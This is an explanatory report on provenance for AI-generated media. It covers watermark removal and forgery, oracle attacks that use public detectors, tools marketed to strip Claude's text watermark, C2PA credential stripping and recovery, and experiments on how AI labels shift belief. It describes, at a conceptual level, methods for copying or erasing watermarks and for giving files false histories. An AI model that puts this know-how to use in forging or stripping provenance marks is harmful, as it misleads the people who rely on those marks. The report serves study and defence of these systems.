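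Attackers may not need to remove a watermark if nobody checks for it. In June 2026 a reporter for China's *Southern Metropolis Daily* posted AI-made pictures of jewellery on several social platforms, which labelled them as AI within ten minutes. 尹 (2026) reports in *几块钱抹掉AI生成图水印绕过平台！去AI标识工具藏风险* that the labels no longer appeared after cheap "de-labelling" tools had processed the same pictures. Followers of the fictional jewellery brand soon asked how to buy its earrings. An expert told the reporter that these tools changed the metadata and surface texture but would leave a true hidden watermark in place. If so, the platforms could have caught the pictures by checking for one. Experts said that checking every upload this thoroughly would cost too much and slow down posting.

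### Why forgery can do more harm

An image whose watermark has been removed looks like most images, which never had one, so a missing watermark is weak evidence of where an image came from. A forged watermark produces a positive result, which people have good reason to take seriously. According to *Reject and Report* (2026), a forger can use this to make harmful content appear to come from a particular company's model, or to make an authentic photograph appear AI-generated.

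Forging watermarks can weaken the evidence from a positive result much more than removing them does. Suppose a detector flags 99% of marked AI pictures and wrongly flags 0.1% of real photographs. A positive result is then 990 times as likely for an AI picture as for a photograph. If attackers remove the mark from one AI picture in ten, that ratio falls only to 891. If they instead forge the mark on one photograph in a hundred, it falls to about 90. Forgers would also choose their targets, so false marks would tend to appear on the photographs that matter most.

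Developers measure a watermark detector's false positive rate on images without watermarks, so the rate only reflects how often the detector finds a watermark by chance. A low rate does not protect against someone deliberately adding a watermark to an image.

Published attacks show that copying a mark can be easy. *PP-Mark* (2026) tested two well-known watermarks, Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, which image generators hide in the random noise from which they build a picture. Researchers copied the marks from one picture to another that had never had them. With detectors set to a 1% false positive rate, the copied marks passed 92–97% of the time for Tree-Ring and every time for Gaussian Shading. The attackers didn't need to know the watermark's design, but they used the same image model as their target, which probably helped.

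These two marks are easy to copy because they are tied to the starting noise rather than to what the picture shows. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) explains that a forger can transfer the signal to an existing picture or generate a new one that carries it. *Reject and Report* gives an example of a mark copied from an AI picture onto a real photograph from an American military archive.

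SynthID belongs to a different family, which adds marks to finished pictures, but marks of this kind can also be forged. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2025) describes forging them from a single marked picture, again without knowing the watermarking model. Google tries to prevent this by making each mark depend on the picture it is in, and trains its system so that a mark moved to another picture should fail. Gowal and colleagues also suggest keeping fingerprints of all generated pictures and accepting a mark only if the picture matches one of them. A real photograph with a copied mark should then be rejected because it matches no fingerprint. This requires a large database, and the more pictures it holds, the more accidental matches it will produce.

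### Can a watermark be as hard to forge as a signature?

A digital signature is hard to copy onto another file because it covers an exact hash of the original. A watermark can't use an exact hash because it has to survive cropping and compression. To resist copying, it would have to be valid on every permitted version of the original picture and on nothing else.

*On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) proves that such a mark could exist if certain components did. The software would compute a short description of the picture that stays the same under ordinary editing, sign it, and hide both the description and the signature in the picture. Anyone could then check the mark with a public key, and nobody could forge it without the private one. The watermark would need room for

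c ≥ δ + n

bits, where δ is the length of the signature and n the length of the description.

Current watermarks are too small to hold a digital signature. A common ECDSA signature takes 512 bits and a post-quantum ML-DSA signature would need about 19,000, while SynthID-O holds 136 bits in total. The signature would also have to cover a description of the picture, which is difficult to design because it must stay the same when somebody brightens the picture but change when somebody replaces the face. An attacker who finds two different pictures with the same description can move the signature from one to the other.

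Researchers are also trying other designs. *PP-Mark* proposes a mark that the public can verify, and in its tests fewer than 1% of forgeries passed, no more than expected by chance. *Reject and Report* proposes a detector that can flag suspected forgeries. Both results come from the designs' own developers, and new watermarks often look secure until other people attack them.

### Should everyone be able to use the detector?

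The public gets little use from a watermark that nobody can check, but a detector that anyone can use also lets attackers find out whether their attempts have worked. They can alter a picture, run the detector, and repeat until the result changes. Security researchers call this an oracle attack, and it works for forging watermarks as well as removing them. *MarkNull* used Gemini's public check to learn which of its attempts on SynthID had succeeded.

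Young and colleagues therefore want companies to add further safeguards, such as several watermarks in each picture or separate keys, before they open their detectors. A company could let the public test for one mark and reserve another for investigators. An attacker who removed the public mark would not know whether the second one was still there. Gowal and colleagues suggest limiting how many queries a user can make. Such a limit hardly affects a journalist with one suspicious picture, but it slows an attacker who needs thousands of answers, at least until the attacker opens more accounts.

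A closed detector has a drawback too, because outsiders can't check its results. Secrecy also protects less than it seems to, since the impossibility result and several of the forgery methods work without any detector. Still, an attacker who can't test a fake before publishing it has to guess whether the watermark is gone.

### The removal tools of August 2026

Anthropic's decision to watermark Claude's text soon put users of removal software in that position. Within days of the announcement, developers released several tools that were supposed to erase the mark. On 13 August, SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) reported that one project had over 4,500 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of interest. *Anthropic’s AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the count at more than 14,000 by 19 August. American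 searches for such tools had risen by 60% in a week, and some subscribers had cancelled Claude over the watermark.

SC Media, summarising a BleepingComputer investigation, reported that nobody could verify the tools' claims because Anthropic had not released a way to detect the mark. Many of the tools only deleted metadata or hidden characters, which cannot affect Claude's text watermark because it lies in the choice of words. Removing it would take substantial rewriting, and Guillaume Meyer, who developed the most popular tool, admitted that this part of his tool did not yet work. Stanciuc later wrote that the tool rewrites text, but still with no guarantee that this removes the mark.

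Some early users may have been trying to remove a watermark that wasn't there. Stanciuc wrote that Claude's output had been marked since 2 August, but on 14 August Anthropic was still writing that "future" models would carry the watermark and that older ones would follow over the coming months. Users could not tell whether they had removed a watermark or the text had never had one. SC Media also warned of a supply-chain risk because people were installing new software from strangers based on untested claims.

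Meyer told Business Insider that he supports attribution but objects to the watermark because it "treats authorship as a binary thing", whether Claude wrote a text or only helped to edit it. Anthropic acknowledges this limit. But a tool that erases the mark does not make the record more precise, because it removes the evidence for texts that Claude wrote entirely as well as for those it only edited.

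By early December, Anthropic had listed text watermarking for most of its current and older models. Independent researchers with access to its detector could now run the tools on texts known to carry the watermark and publish how often it survives.

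## What happens when a credential is stripped from a file?

Removing a Content Credential takes almost no effort, less than removing a good watermark, and much of the software that does it does so only as a side effect of resizing pictures. C2PA's remedy is to keep another copy of the manifest online and use a watermark or fingerprint to find it. This may recover a picture's history, but it usually doesn't prove that the history belongs to the exact picture on the reader's screen.

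### Why stripping needs no attack

An image file stores the compressed pixels in one part and the manifest in another. A program that only displays the picture can ignore the manifest. When somebody uploads the newspaper's picture of a flooded street to a social network, the network's software may decode the pixels, shrink them, compress them again and write a new file. Unless the developers have set up the software to copy the manifest, the new file won't contain it. A screenshot also loses the manifest because it records only what the screen shows.

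A network that shrinks a picture would have to sign a new manifest for it, not just copy the old one into the new file. C2PA's implementation guidance says that platforms without C2PA support routinely remove or corrupt metadata. Citing a 2019 survey, it says many publishers also remove metadata from their images, including *The New York Times*, which joined two of the projects that led to C2PA.

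The signature can't prevent a credential from being stripped, because it is removed along with the manifest. C2PA's threat model states that the standard offers no protection against complete removal, and treats such removal as a loss of availability, not integrity.

### What a missing credential means

Suppose that 10% of photographs and 60% of AI-made pictures start with a credential, and that nine in ten credentials are lost before the pictures reach a reader. Then 99% of the photographs and 94% of the AI pictures arrive without one, so a reader can infer almost nothing from a missing credential about whether a picture is AI-made. If nobody stripped credentials, 90% of the photographs and 40% of the AI pictures would lack one. A missing credential would then be weak evidence that a picture was a photograph, and people would be mistaken to treat it as a sign of AI.

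A missing credential means more when the source always signs its files. If a newspaper signs every picture and its website preserves the credentials, an unsigned picture on that site is worth checking. The same picture on a social network isn't suspicious just because it lacks a credential, since the platform may have removed it.

Young and colleagues at Microsoft suggest that if people begin to distrust unmarked files, validation tools could display an explicit notice that provenance "cannot be asserted". They have in mind cases such as citizens who record human rights abuses without provenance tools.

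### Finding a manifest through a watermark

A stripped credential can be recovered only if someone has prepared for it in advance. Before the newspaper publishes the flood picture, its software hides an identifier in the pixels as a watermark. It must do this before computing the hard binding, because the watermark changes the pixels. The software then describes the watermark in a soft binding assertion, signs the manifest and sends a copy to an online database called a manifest store.

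C2PA has specified a lookup service for finding the stored copy. If a social network has shrunk the flood picture and dropped its manifest, a reader's browser could use the service like this:

1. The browser looks for a watermark of a type on C2PA's list of soft-binding methods and reads the identifier.
2. It sends the identifier to the lookup service, which returns references to any matching manifests, up to ten by default.
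3. It fetches a manifest from the store, either alone or with the earlier manifests in the picture's history.
4. It checks the manifest's signature and certificate in the usual way.
5. It hashes the picture and compares the result with the hard binding in the manifest.

Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API* describes a working system that reads the identifier from a watermark called TrustMark and uses it to find the manifest in Adobe's store.

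If somebody has copied the newspaper's watermark onto another picture, the identifier in it will lead to the wrong manifest. C2PA's guidance therefore suggests that the signed manifest also contain a fingerprint of the original picture. The browser computes the fingerprint of the picture it has and compares the two. Because it makes only one comparison, it avoids the accidental matches that come from searching a large database. A person can instead compare the picture with a thumbnail in the manifest.

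### Finding a manifest through a fingerprint

If the watermark is gone or never existed, a fingerprint can serve as the search key. One simple method divides a picture into 64 squares and records whether each is lighter or darker than the average, which gives a 64-bit code. Shrinking or compressing the picture should change few of these bits. Other methods break the picture down into waves or use machine learning.

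The publisher computes a code from the picture's visual content in advance and stores it with the manifest. When a reader finds a copy without its manifest, the reader's software computes the code the same way and sends it to the lookup service, which searches for stored codes that differ by only a few bits. Because the match is only approximate, C2PA recommends that the reader then compare the picture with those the service found. An archive can use this method for old photographs without altering them.

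Large databases produce accidental matches. If one unrelated picture in a billion had a code close enough to count as a match, a search of ten billion pictures would return about ten wrong ones. A stricter search would return fewer wrong pictures, but it would also miss more altered copies of the right one.

A fingerprint can also match a picture that has been altered. If a forger changes the name on a street sign in the flood picture, the 64 squares hardly change, so the lookup returns the original's genuine manifest for the false picture. Young and colleagues conclude that fingerprints can't provide high confidence, but consider them useful to investigators who will examine each match.

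### When the hash no longer matches

The final hash check will normally fail for a copy from a social network, because the network has changed the file's bytes. C2PA's specification then requires the validator to reject the recovered manifest, as it would reject an attached one.

The signature on the recovered manifest is still valid, so it proves that the newspaper signed a picture with this history. A thumbnail may show roughly what that picture looked like. But the reader can't prove that the file shows the same picture, because harmless compression and a forger's edit cause the same mismatch between the file and the manifest.

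In one of C2PA's own examples, a browser finds a watermark in a screenshot of an AI-made picture of a flooded monument, displays the Content Credentials icon and reports that AI generated the picture. But the screenshot can't match the original's hash, so under the specification a validator would have to reject the manifest, a problem the example doesn't address. Young and colleagues recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results, and clearly distinguish any others they show.

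A recovered credential describes the original file, and how much that matters for an altered copy depends on what the reader wants to know. An altered copy of an AI-made picture is usually still at least partly AI-made, so a recovered AI label is probably right unless somebody copied the watermark from another image. But an altered news photograph may no longer show what the camera recorded, so a recovered credential can't establish that the copy is accurate.

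Recovering a stripped manifest is most useful before publication. C2PA's guidance describes a broadcaster whose older equipment strips manifests. The broadcaster watermarks each video early in production and later uses the watermark to find the lost manifest. It then signs the finished video with a new manifest that includes the old one and records the gap. Viewers get an exact match again, although they have to trust the broadcaster about what happened during the gap. The North American newsroom whose publishing system removed manifests from photographs could use the same method.

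### Who keeps the manifests?

In its guidance, C2PA expects several linked stores to develop for different industries, such as one that news broadcasters run together. It considers a single store for all content unlikely. Software companies and watermark vendors can also run their own stores. A browser that finds a watermark therefore needs to know which store to search, so C2PA also describes a service that records where each manifest is. Young and colleagues say more research is needed on whether to gather the stores into a central collection or keep them decentralised.

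Fingerprints take up much less space than the material for checking them. Ten billion 64-bit codes fit into 80 gigabytes. If the store also keeps a manifest with a thumbnail for each picture, at an assumed 100 kilobytes each, it needs a million gigabytes. Video needs even more, since the store may hold a fingerprint for every frame and for the soundtrack. Somebody has to pay for this storage for as long as people might want to look up the files. Young and colleagues warn that a store may also be unable to switch to a better fingerprint method. It can't convert the old codes into new ones, and it may not have kept the pictures.

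Lookups also create privacy risks. A store can learn what people are looking at, so C2PA recommends asking readers before each search and sending only the watermark's identifier or the fingerprint, not the picture. A lookup may also reveal a location that a photographer deleted from the manifest before publication, by finding an earlier manifest that contains it. C2PA recommends that stores let creators remove material and decide which manifests the public can search. It also recommends making soft bindings optional.

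If a store goes offline, readers can't recover its manifests even when the watermarks are intact. C2PA's lookup service has separate responses for an unknown manifest and for a fault in the service. Software should tell readers whether the check failed or found no credential. In practice the cause may be unclear, and Young and colleagues repeatedly list a timeout as a probable explanation for a missing manifest. They also warn that an attacker could overload a validation service just before a disinformation campaign. If a store closes permanently, the identifiers in its pictures can no longer be used to retrieve their manifests. An attached manifest avoids these problems because a validator can read it without contacting a store.

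### Microsoft's 60 combinations

Young and colleagues analysed how well attached manifests, watermarks and fingerprints work together. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, and the study treats a valid C2PA manifest as the standard for high confidence, so it is not an outside assessment of whether C2PA is the best system. The study also assumes favourable conditions, in which a company creates and signs the media in a secure data centre, uses all three methods and links their databases.

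The check of the attached manifest has three possible results: the manifest matches the file, does not match, or is absent. The watermark and fingerprint checks have five each, including a failed connection and a manifest missing from the store. This would give 3 × 5 × 5 = 75 combinations, of which the study lists 60 as possible. Grouped by what the checks find, they are:

| Result of the checks | Combinations | Confidence |
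|---|---|---|
| The attached manifest matches the file exactly | 16 | High |
| The watermark leads to a stored manifest that matches exactly | 4 | High |
| The watermark leads to a stored manifest that does not match | 10 | Low |
| The watermark leads to no manifest, but the fingerprint is in the database | 18 | Lowest |
| Neither the watermark nor the fingerprint gives a usable result | 12 | Cannot be asserted |

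The last four rows apply only when the attached manifest is missing or does not match.

The 20 high-confidence combinations follow two routes, both of which require an exact match. High confidence means that the file is the one the signer signed and that nobody has changed the signer's statements. The numbers count combinations, so the share of pictures that would pass could differ from a third. Young and colleagues expect most files to give no result until C2PA is more common.

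The watermark route gives high confidence only if somebody deletes or replaces the manifest and leaves the rest of the file alone. If a platform also compresses the picture, as often happens on social media, the watermark may survive, but the hash won't match and confidence drops to low.

The study seems too strict about some fingerprint matches. In eight combinations, the fingerprint leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file exactly, yet the study rates them low or lowest. Only some of the eight contain conflicting evidence that could indicate tampering. An exact match should be equally strong however the software found the manifest, and the study credits its high-confidence results to the exact hash. The low rating is fair for altered copies, because the fingerprint shows only a resemblance.

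### Replaced credentials and false matches

A forger can strip a credential and attach a new one. In an example from C2PA's guidance, a man does this to a citizen journalist's old video of civil unrest to present it as recent. A suspicious news producer looks up the video through its soft binding and finds the original manifest, whose time-stamp is years older. This is good evidence against the forger, because an honest time-stamping authority would not have backdated a time-stamp.

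The method works only if the software keeps checking after it finds a valid manifest. In the sequence Young and colleagues describe, the software stops once the attached manifest is valid and matches the file. If the forger had a trusted certificate, his manifest would pass and the software would not look for the older one. The study's table has no row for a file that matches its attached manifest but has a watermark leading to a different manifest that does not match the file.

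Honest editing can also produce that pattern, since an edited picture gets a new manifest and may keep its old watermark. But an honest editor's manifest would normally list the earlier version as an ingredient, which software could check. Young and colleagues describe how best to check whether a tool has found the expected provenance as an important open question.

Soft bindings can also give a file the wrong history. C2PA's threat model describes forgers who make a false picture match the fingerprint of a genuine one, or who register a false manifest so that a search using a genuine picture returns it. Operators of manifest stores can make this harder by controlling who may add manifests. The hash check would fail in both cases, but it also fails for every compressed copy, so the failure would not look unusual.

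An attacker can replace a file's watermark with another. In C2PA's example, a forger does this to a journalist's audio recording and registers a false manifest under the new watermark. A listener who looks up the new watermark finds the forger's account of the recording. C2PA expects the listener to notice that the journalist did not sign the manifest, but to do that the listener has to know who made the recording.

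Young and colleagues expect recovered manifests to help investigators mainly against unsophisticated attackers. They expect the most advanced attackers, such as those working for governments, to be able to defeat manifests, watermarks and fingerprints, even when companies use the best available versions of all three.

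## Can a file pass its checks and still mislead people?

A file with a valid manifest and an intact watermark can still deceive people if the signer leaves something out. Suppose somebody makes a picture of a flooded street with an AI model that adds a watermark, opens it in an editing program, crops it and exports it with a new Content Credential. The credential accurately records the crop but doesn't mention AI, so a reader who checks only the credential will probably take the picture for an edited photograph. The watermark would correct this impression, but usually nothing prompts software to check for one after it finds a valid manifest.

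### A valid manifest and a contradictory watermark

Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, created this situation on purpose. They generated 500 pictures with an AI model and prepared each one in four versions:

- with no manifest and no watermark
- with a watermark only
- with a watermark and a manifest that disclosed the use of AI
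- with a watermark and a manifest that recorded only an edit

They then made three more versions of the last kind by compressing the picture, cropping it or imitating a screenshot before signing it. The seven versions of each of the 500 pictures gave 3,500 test cases.

The researchers also submitted one of the pictures to the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify tool. With the honest manifest attached, the tool labeled the picture as AI-generated. With the other manifest, it labeled the same picture as edited by a person and showed nothing about AI.

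Their remedy is a joint check, which reads both marks and compares them:

| What the software finds | Classification |
|---|---|
| No valid manifest and no watermark | No evidence of origin |
| A watermark only | AI-made, with no recorded history |
| A valid manifest only | Authenticated content |
| Both, and the manifest discloses AI | Consistent disclosure of AI |
| Both, and the manifest does not disclose AI | Contradiction, or "authenticated fake" |

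The joint check classified all 3,500 cases correctly, including the 2,000 contradictions. The watermark, Meta's Pixel Seal, hides 256 bits, and the detector counted the watermark as present if it read more than 192 of those bits correctly. It read about 231 correctly even in the most damaged picture.

### How much the perfect score proves

The researchers added the watermarks themselves, so they knew which 256 bits to look for, and they altered the pictures only in mild, everyday ways. Once the validator and the detector had each returned the correct result, combining the results only required finding the right row in the table. A newsroom or social network would need detectors for many companies' watermarks, and some companies restrict access to their detectors.

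The test also used only pictures from the AI model, with no camera photographs. None had a valid manifest without a watermark, so the case in the third row of the table was never tested. The study therefore can't show how often the check would wrongly flag a genuine signed photograph. Even for the unmarked pictures it did include, finding no false alarms in 500 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%.

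The certificates are another weakness of the study. Nemecek and colleagues issued their own instead of getting one from an authority on C2PA's trust list. The Verify tool warned that it did not recognise the issuer, and a validator that strictly enforced the list would have rejected both the honest and the misleading manifests. The researchers argue that a commercial certificate would remove the warning but leave the contradiction in place. This is plausible, because the trust list covers signing products, not the completeness of each statement they sign. But the researchers did not test this with a product on the list.

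The misleading manifest was also slightly irregular because it recorded only an edit, without the required statement that the software had created or opened the file. A signer could easily fix this by truthfully adding that the program opened an existing picture, which would still reveal nothing about AI.

A contradiction between a file's signature and its watermark doesn't show which one is wrong. If somebody copied an AI watermark onto a genuine photograph that a camera had signed, the joint check would label the photograph an "authenticated fake". If an attacker managed to remove the watermark from an AI picture, the check would label it "authenticated content". It would be safer for the software to report the disagreement and leave the verdict to a person with other evidence.

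Nemecek and colleagues also suggest that C2PA require signing software to look for a watermark before issuing a manifest. This would help most with honest users, who may not know that a picture they are editing came from an AI model. A dishonest user could choose a program that skips the check, unless C2PA kept such programs off its trust list.

### Reversal attacks from the viewer's side

In one kind of reversal attack, somebody makes a trivial AI edit to a genuine photograph so that a truthful record of the edit discredits the whole picture. Young and colleagues compare what two websites might then show. One might read only the watermark and label the picture as AI-generated or modified, which gives anyone who dislikes it something official-looking to cite. The other might read the full manifest, show a thumbnail of the original and outline the edited area, so that viewers can see the change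 doesn't matter. A genuine photograph can also be discredited this way without an attacker, since some photo apps apply AI touch-ups automatically and the photographer may not notice.

An attacker might also do the reverse and give an AI-made picture a camera's credential, using a stolen certificate or, as with the Nikon Z6 III, a fault in the camera. Viewers then see a valid signature and a statement that a camera took the picture, which makes it more persuasive than a picture with no credential. A website can withhold the credential or warn that its security is low, but only if somebody has reported the problem. Better displays can therefore help a lot against the first attack but much less against this one. Preventing it depends mainly on how well manufacturers protect their cameras and keys.

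A third attack exploits unsigned metadata. Suppose a camera without C2PA writes the date into a photograph's Exif block, and somebody changes it so that a current event appears to be years old. A website that displays this date in its provenance panel makes it look verified when it isn't. Young and colleagues recommend that validation tools rely on signed metadata, in which case the panel would show no date for this photograph.

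### Which displays reduce the harm?

Young and colleagues want tools to show where a picture was edited and, if possible, what it looked like before. They also want social media sites to let people download the whole manifest, because a feed has no room for the details. When a tool can't reach a firm conclusion, it should show why.

Visible labels on a picture also need to be checked, since anyone can add one. Young and colleagues suggest that software check whether a visible label matches the signed record. They also call for a consistent label design across platforms, so that people don't have to learn a different symbol for each site.

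These proposals are sensible, but the Microsoft team left testing them on viewers to later research. The proposals also depend on an honest signer, since a dishonest one can supply a misleading thumbnail or fail to mention an edited area. Most people scrolling through a feed may also never open the panel.

### An early test of credentials on readers

In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Feng, Ritchie and colleagues tested how people respond to this kind of history. They showed 595 people in the United States and Britain a mock Twitter feed with nine posts and asked how much they agreed with a claim about each picture or video. The participants then saw the same feed with a C2PA-style history they could open for each post.

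The histories helped most with composites, which are several pictures combined, in these cases to deceive. Agreement with the false claims about them fell by 0.8 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale. The histories helped less with other posts, and ratings of non-news posts that were not composites moved no closer to the truth on average. One of these posts used a real photograph of a meteor that seemed to be falling into a volcano, although it had probably landed about ten kilometres away. The photograph could have a complete and accurate history and still mislead people who believed the caption.

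Feng and colleagues gave some posts a history marked "incomplete" or "invalid", and participants treated these faults in the record as evidence against the picture. A history can be incomplete simply because somebody edited the picture in a program that does not support C2PA. But people who saw a genuine news article with an incomplete history lowered their ratings by 0.43 points more than people who saw it with a normal one. When an honest post had an invalid history, agreement with its true claim fell by 1.24 points.

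The participants may have paid more attention than ordinary users, because they had just seen an introduction to the panel and had to rate every post. Some results also rest on very few posts, and the finding about incomplete histories comes from a single article. The result is still worrying, because websites and old software often damage credentials by accident. It supports C2PA's advice not to display the contents of a manifest that fails, although a bare warning could have a similar effect. Feng and colleagues also tested the name "Content Credentials" against three alternatives and found no significant difference.

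### What AI labels do to belief

Most of the later experiments tested a simpler label, one stating that AI generated the content. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, ran two experiments in late 2023 with 7,579 Americans in total. Each person saw one social media post, with or without a label, containing an AI-made picture that fact-checkers had found misleading. Because every post was misleading, the experiments could show whether labels reduce belief, but not whether they help people tell true from false.

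Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, designed their experiment to separate the truth of a post's claim from the origin of its picture. They asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge 24 posts, six for each combination of a true or false claim with a real photograph or an AI picture. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels on all the AI pictures, and a third saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts.

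Two other projects looked at what happens when only some AI pictures have labels, as is likely on a real platform. In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users six real news photographs and six AI pictures. In the groups that saw labels, three of the six AI pictures were labeled. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments, with 11,044 people in total, on political news posts.

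| Study | False items with a label | True claims with a label | Items without a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues | Belief fell by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations | Not tested | Not tested |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | 84.9% correctly judged false, against 82.1% without the label | People believed them less | People believed false claims with real photographs more |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Perceived authenticity fell by about 0.27 standard deviations | Not tested | Perceived authenticity rose by about 0.05 standard deviations |
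| *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* | Perceived authenticity and belief fell | Belief and willingness to share fell | Perceived authenticity rose |

A fall of 0.25 standard deviations is modest. If belief follows a bell curve, the average person who saw a label believed the post about as much as someone at the 40th percentile of those who saw no label. The label's wording made some difference. In the first experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and a "manipulated" label by 0.27. The "AI-generated" label had no significant effect on whether people said they would share the post.

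The effect on true claims is the more serious problem. A label about how a picture was made should not, by itself, change anyone's opinion of a true claim, but people used it to judge whether the claim was true. In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, labels made people slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones. Their average score on a standard measure of this ability fell from 0.47 to 0.41, where zero means guessing. The drop was barely statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that labels do net harm, but it does not support the hope that labels make people think harder about what they see.

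The researchers could not find enough real posts that paired true claims with AI pictures, so they created some by rewriting the captions of false posts to make them true. If news organisations illustrate accurate stories with AI pictures more often, people may stop treating the label as a sign that a claim is false.

People also followed the wrong labels. They were less likely to recognise a false claim with an AI picture when some AI pictures were missing their labels. Even in the group that saw only correct labels, 67% thought they had noticed AI pictures without a label, and 49% thought that some real photographs had been labelled as AI. Höltervennhoff and colleagues recall that Meta hastily changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI Info" after users complained that it had flagged their images wrongly. The new wording is a weaker claim but also less informative. Still, 76% of those who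 saw labels in the experiment wanted them on real platforms.

### When some AI pictures have no label

People may reason that a platform labels AI pictures, so a picture without a label must be real. The results of Pawelczyk and colleagues allow a rough estimate of when this side effect outweighs the benefit. Let s be the share of AI pictures that have a label. Labels lower the average perceived authenticity of AI pictures if

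0.27 × s > 0.054 × (1 − s)

which is true when s is more than about one sixth. Below that share, the small gain for the many unlabelled AI pictures would outweigh the larger loss for the few labelled ones. The estimate assumes that the side effect is just as strong when labels are rare. It is probably weaker, since people who seldom see a label have less reason to notice when one is missing, and the true break-even point would then be lower.

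Real photographs in the experiment had no label either. Greater belief in them is welcome if they show what they appear to show, but harmful if somebody has attached a false caption. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels on AI pictures made people more likely to believe false claims accompanied by real photographs. An old photograph presented as new would also become more believable, and correct AI labels cannot prevent this.

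### Do labels on text work the same way?

Results for text are less consistent. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, an early study, found that people doubted headlines with an AI label, even when the headlines were true or written by a person, and assumed that AI had produced the whole story. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that this study did not find the side effect on unlabeled items that they found for pictures.

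*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) also found that labels reduced perceived accuracy but had few wider effects. It used a random sample of British adults, which represents the population better than the volunteer panels in the picture experiments. By contrast, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found no significant effect on how persuasive messages about four policy proposals were, how accurate people thought they were, or whether people would share them. About 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, so the labels had been noticed.

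The Debrief described an experiment with more than 400 people in which an AI label made false science posts more credible and accurate ones less credible. This single experiment conflicts with larger ones and doesn't outweigh them, but it is a reason not to assume that a label will always make people more cautious. Their reaction may depend on whether they expect AI to be good at the subject.

### People can believe a warning and still use the video

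A video can still influence people after a label has convinced them it is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. The first two used a video of a fictional official apparently admitting to taking a bribe. Some participants saw an actor's real performance, others saw a deepfake of it, and a comparison group saw a version in which noise covered the confession.

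In the second experiment, the researchers counted how many people thought the official guilty and gave the video as a reason:

| Warning before the video | Deepfake | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| A general warning that deepfakes exist | 62.5% | 82.1% |
| A warning that this video is a deepfake | 47.1% | 65.8% |

In the comparison group, the figure was about 10%. The specific warning therefore removed roughly half of the deepfake's influence. Some people presumably did not believe the warning, but that doesn't explain all of the remaining influence. In the first experiment, 52 of the people who received the warning agreed that the video was a deepfake, and 28 of those 52 still relied on it to conclude that the official was guilty.

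The fictional setting makes this hard to interpret. Participants knew only what the experiment told them about the official, and Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that some may have treated the confession as part of the story even if the video was fake. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* later found the same partial effect in two experiments with a deepfake of a witness making an accusation. Giving people further reasons to distrust the witness did not make the warning work better.

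The right-hand column of the table shows how a false warning can protect a guilty person. When the researchers wrongly told viewers that the real video was a deepfake, the share who relied on it to find the official guilty fell from 90% to 66%. The third experiment, which used a different video, found no significant effect of this kind. General warnings also lowered belief in the official's guilt, even among people who saw the real video, without making them more likely to call it fake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against using such warnings.

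### False assurance

Careless promotion can lead more people to mistake a statement about a file's origin for confirmation that its content is true. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* says C2PA's advocates sometimes overstate what the technology delivers. It cites a three-minute Adobe video from 2025 as misleading promotion but doesn't explain what is wrong with it. A clearer example is Truepic's promise that credentials would assure Arizona's voters of a picture's authenticity, which is more than a signature can show.

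The critics worry that policymakers and the public will trust the system too much, and they want C2PA to state its limits more clearly. Microsoft, one of C2PA's founders, largely agrees. Young and colleagues report general confusion about what these methods are for, and call for education so that people know how much protection to expect. Better wording would be an easier first step. "Signed by this newspaper on 3 May" is a more accurate description of what a validator has checked than "verified" or "authentic".

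### Genuine pictures that people don't believe

Distrust of real pictures is already common. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency's photograph or a similar AI-generated picture. Many of those who saw the photograph thought it was AI-generated. People who believed the picture was AI-generated were about ten percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter or to rate the outlet highly, even when it was a real photograph. Labels reduced this effect a little but did little to correct the mistaken beliefs.

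Adena and colleagues conclude that these beliefs drive behaviour, but the experiment randomly assigned the pictures, not the beliefs. People who already distrust an outlet may be quicker to think its photographs are fake, so the ten-point gap may partly reflect existing distrust.

In a January 2026 article about Iran in *The Atlantic*, cited by Young and colleagues, Mahsa Alimardani argues that the mere suspicion of AI manipulation helps those "who have the most to hide". Young and colleagues also note that people now use the results of AI detection tools to dismiss authentic content. A wrong or ambiguous result is more useful for this than a bare denial because it looks like independent evidence.

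Credentials for genuine photographs could help the photographers who have them but put people without them at a disadvantage. In March 2025 the human rights organisation WITNESS warned of a "great digital divide" between content with provenance and content without it. Someone who films police violence on an old phone may have no way to sign the video. If viewers come to expect a credential, they may doubt such recordings first, even when a recording is the only evidence of the event.

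The experiments on labels do not directly test whether people would distrust genuine pictures that carry no provenance mark. They found that unlabelled pictures look more real when platforms label AI pictures, but unmarked pictures should look less real if cameras and newspapers mark genuine ones. The closest evidence comes from Feng and colleagues, who found that people rated posts with a normal history slightly higher when other posts in the feed had faulty histories. The difference was less than a tenth of a point, and every post in that feed had some kind of history, so the experiment did not show how people treat a genuine post without one.

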